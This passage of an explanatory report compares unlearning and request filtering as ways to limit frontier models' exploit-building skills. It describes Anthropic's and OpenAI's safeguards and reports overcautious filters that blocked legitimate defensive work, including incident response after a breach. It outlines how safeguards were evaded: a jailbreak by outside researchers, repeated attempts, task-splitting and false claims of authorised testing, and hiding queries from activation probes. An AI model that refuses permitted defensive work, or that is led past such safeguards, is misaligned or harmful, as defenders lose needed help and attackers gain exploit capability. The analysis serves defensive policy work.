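Removing the skill from one model makes new exploits more expensive because attackers have to switch to the best remaining model. Suppose a developer removed it from a model as strong as Mythos 5.1, and an attacker turned to GLM-5.3 instead. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits and GLM-5.3 produced 50, which suggests the attacker would need about 4.4 times as many attempts per exploit. AISI estimated that a long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. If the same price ratio held between GLM-5.3 and the stronger model, each exploit would cost about 2.4 times as much. The increase would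 be far larger for any flaw that GLM-5.3 can't exploit however often it tries, since the attacker might need weeks of an expert's time.

An attacker would lose little by switching to GLM-5.3 if the developer's model were no better at exploitation. Removing exploitation skills is therefore most useful in the strongest closed models, but an open-weight model may match each of them within four to seven months.

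## Keeping the skill and restricting its use

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly left exploitation skill in their strongest models and restricted its use. They trained the models to refuse some requests, added filters that check users' requests, and gave vetted security workers versions with fewer limits. The restricted models can still build exploits, so an attacker only has to get a request past the controls.

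### How Anthropic filters requests

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes a filter with two stages. First, a small classifier called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so checking them should take little extra compute. When the probe flags something, a separate language model trained as a classifier uses the conversation and the probe's output to decide whether to block the conversation.

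Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. It then added attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because they could enable large-scale abuse.

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. The probe flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the rest, so the classifier processes 50,940 requests instead of a million. If the classifier blocks 98% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 970 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Only one in a thousand harmless requests is blocked, but just over half of all blocks are mistakes. The ten harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the classifier.

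When the filter blocks a request to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers it by default, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Developers can switch on the same fallback in their own software. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the filter therefore still gets help, though from a weaker model. Opus 4.8 is also far worse at building exploits and has its own safeguards, which limits the help it gives someone who wants one.

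### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but only Fable 5, the public version, has the full set of filters on cyber requests. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, evasion, data theft | Block everything |
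| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, lateral movement, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching known flaws, incident response, taking malicious software apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

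The first two categories contain the skills that removal targets. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited skills, including evasion. It says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A filter can treat a vetted penetration tester differently from a stranger who sends the same request, but a model that has lost the skill can't help either of them.

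Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

The rule about flaws that other models can't find is harder to apply, because it depends on what those models can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java library. A model that could have found it in December 2021 would have helped attackers greatly, but today every scanner detects it. The filter also has to estimate how hard a flaw will be to find before the model has found it.

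Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different tasks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department responded with export controls and the model became temporarily unavailable. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to the same account, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the Amazon researchers' method.

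Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through. Repeated attempts would also make the person easier to notice, which is why Anthropic monitors use.

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that the industry needs a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Its draft scale runs from 0 to 4, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. A jailbreak that gets the filter to allow a harmless security question would score 0.

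### Source code against compiled programs

Anthropic changed what the filter blocks for Opus 5. The filter lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but it blocks the same search in binaries, which are programs compiled into machine instructions. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

Anthropic reasons that searching source code is part of ordinary software development, while attackers often have to work without the source. This makes sense when the source is private. The company that makes the sign-in screen from the earlier example can give Opus 5 its code to review, but an outsider who buys a screen gets only the binary.

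However, anyone can download the source code of open-source software, including FreeBSD, Linux and Firefox, which contained the flaws described earlier. The filter therefore can't use access to the source to distinguish a Linux maintainer from someone planning to attack Linux servers.

Some defenders also have only binaries. A hospital may want to check the software in a device it has bought, and a company may depend on a program whose maker no longer exists. Analysts who investigate malicious software rarely have its source code. Anthropic classes their work as benign, but both their work and the search for flaws in a binary involve reading machine instructions, so the filter has to distinguish them by purpose. Decompilers also make work on binaries harder to distinguish from work on source code, because they turn machine instructions back into something like source code.

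Access to source code is therefore fairly good evidence that someone owns a private program, but when the program is open source, it is poor evidence of what they intend to do. The block on exploit generation separates defence from offence better, because most developers can stop once they have confirmed and patched a flaw. But an attacker could find a flaw with Opus 5, which Anthropic says is nearly as good at this as Mythos 5, and then exploit it with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

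### What the filters cost defenders

Anthropic expects the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Bansal puts Fable 5's fallback rate at under 5%, so an 85% cut would bring it below 0.75%. On one coding benchmark, the filters reportedly flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls and 5% of Opus 5's. That would be an 88% reduction, in line with Anthropic's estimate, but the benchmark figures are unconfirmed because Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include them and their original source is unclear.

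A low average block rate can hide a heavy burden on a few users. If 1% of users did security work, and the filter blocked half of their requests and nobody else's, it would block only 0.5% of all requests, assuming every user sent the same number.

To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic took cyber-related conversations from users of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as secure coding and incident response. Opus 5's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, and it caught nearly as many harmful requests in a separate set. If both results are right, many of Fable 5's blocks added little protection. The defensive sample may understate how often the filters block defensive work, because security workers whose requests kept failing on the older models had probably taken that work elsewhere.

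The model's own refusals seem to be a much smaller problem for ordinary users. In a test without the filters, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless single requests on sensitive subjects. The requests covered 16 policy areas, so the rate for cybersecurity alone could be higher.

Filters can also lower coding scores. When Anthropic ran Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark, it used Opus 4.8 whenever the filter blocked Fable 5 or Opus 5, so the published scores include some of this reduction. Opus 5 still came first, which suggests that the filter had little effect on that kind of work.

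Defenders' complaints are mostly about Fable 5 and earlier controls. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force team, said Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." SC Media also reports that the security researcher Matt Suiche set off the safeguards by asking for secure code. Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models.

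The most serious case came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators needed to reverse-engineer what the attackers had left behind, but safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this work as attempted exploitation. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic's policy classes both incident response and malware analysis as benign, so the filter blocked work it was supposed to allow, at a time when delay could have been harmful.

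### Access for vetted users

Anthropic offers such users its Cyber Verification Program. Members get a version of Opus 5 with fewer blocks, which lets them hunt for bug bounties and research and confirm vulnerabilities. Companies can apply separately to have the blocks on penetration testing removed. The program is useful to a security team that joins in advance, but much less useful to a company that discovers a break-in before it has applied.

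OpenAI has arranged its access programme, Daybreak, in levels from the start. In May 2026 it offered the general GPT-5.5, the same model with eased restrictions for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber, as CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) replaced this arrangement in August with two tiers for approved users:

- **Daybreak Blue** removes the filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, handling incidents and checking patches.
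- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models with extra security training, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for exploit development and authorised attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security tasks, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login, and Daybreak Blue barely changes that rate. Without the filters, the model completed 2.0%, because it still refused nearly all of the requests itself. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

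One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that gets past the password protection on a Mac and reads a browser's stored login data. A company that only patches software loses little if such a request is refused. The measure also doesn't cover the defensive jobs that Blue is meant for, so the 2.0% figure doesn't show that the tier is useless.

Some researchers still consider Daybreak Blue too weak. According to The Vanguard USA, which relays a TechCrunch report, they complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The objection is fair from people who have to build exploits for their work and can't get into Daybreak Red, but it is weaker for the larger number of defenders who can do their jobs with a crash and a patch.

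GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access is also better at exploitation than its refusal rates suggest. On ExploitBench, it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the usual limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. It refuses nearly every direct request for an exploit but will build one in a benchmark, so its refusals evidently depend on how a task looks. They may not stop someone who can disguise an attack as research.

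The gap between the tiers has since grown. In November, Daybreak Red customers became the first to get GPT-6 Cyber. It completed 100% of requests for general security work and patching, 96% of those for exploits and 97% of those for authorised red teaming, according to Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026). OpenAI rates the model Critical, the highest risk level in its safety framework (Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*).

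Such a model makes every approved account valuable to a thief. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires a legal declaration that their work is authorised. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to sign in. Business Today reports that OpenAI accepts connections to high-risk tools in Daybreak Red only from approved network addresses. These checks address a weakness that the GTG-1002 group exploited when it persuaded Claude Code that the work was authorised testing. They don't stop an approved user who decides to misuse the model. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from the models' own behaviour.

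### Filtering compared with removal

| Question | Filtering | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the weights become public? | The filter stays on the developer's servers | The loss stays in the weights, but further training may reverse it |
| How well does it resist misuse? | Anyone who gets past it has the full skill | There is no skill to unlock if removal worked, though tools and other models can replace some of it |
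| Can vetted users have the skill? | Yes, the developer can lift the filter for their accounts | Only if the developer keeps another model or a detachable part |
| What happens to ordinary coding? | The filter wrongly blocks some requests and leaves the other answers alone | Any answer may get worse |
| Can outsiders check it? | They can try requests, but can't inspect the filter | They can test it thoroughly only with access to the weights |

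Removal has its clearest advantage when weights become public, whether a developer releases them or a thief copies them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a 293-day study of open models running on publicly reachable computers. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which ran the study, found hundreds of cases in which somebody had explicitly removed the safeguards. But the same people could also try to restore a removed skill, and the relearning experiments described earlier suggest that they would often succeed.

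On a hosted model, filters have the better test record. Anthropic had another model attack Opus 5's safeguards on tasks such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. The attacker could make 400 calls, see what the filter blocked, and go back to try another approach. It rarely succeeded. Three outside companies then tried:

- Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work on others.
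- 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none in 150 attempts per task.

Fable 5's history is a reason for caution, since it too had passed long tests before the Amazon researchers got past its restrictions. An attacker can also divide a job into pieces that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did. Removal would not have this weakness, because a model without the skill can't build an exploit, even if the request is falsely described. But no published experiment has shown that removal works on a model strong enough for this advantage to matter.

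The main practical reason to filter exploitation skills rather than remove them is that vetted users need them. Anthropic can serve Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from one set of weights, and OpenAI can move a customer from general access to Blue by lifting its filters. A developer that removed the skills from its model would have to keep the original for red teams, and would therefore still have to guard a dangerous set of weights. The routing method described earlier would at least avoid training two models, but it has not been tested on cyber material.

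In ordinary coding, a filter's mistakes are usually easier to notice than damage from unlearning. A programmer can usually tell when a filter has blocked a harmless debugging request, and may be able to appeal or use another model. If unlearning has damaged the model's understanding of memory, the programmer may get a worse patch with no warning. Filters are also quicker to correct. Anthropic loosened its filter within weeks of Fable 5's return, whereas repairing an unlearned model means training it again. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same set of patches, so their overall effect on programmers is unknown.

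Outsiders can't fully verify either approach. Researchers can send requests to Fable 5 and report jailbreaks through a public programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws. But Anthropic says its classifiers may change over time, so test results may go out of date. Removal from a hosted model is even harder to check, because outsiders can't tell a missing skill from a refusal or a filter.

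A developer can combine these approaches. Opus 5 already has filters and, according to Anthropic, had no deliberate cyber training. But some kinds of unlearning could interfere with filtering. LIRA trains a model so that offensive questions look ordinary to a classifier that reads its activations, and Anthropic's probe is such a classifier. If LIRA hid the offensive questions without removing the underlying skill, the probe might miss the requests it was meant to catch.
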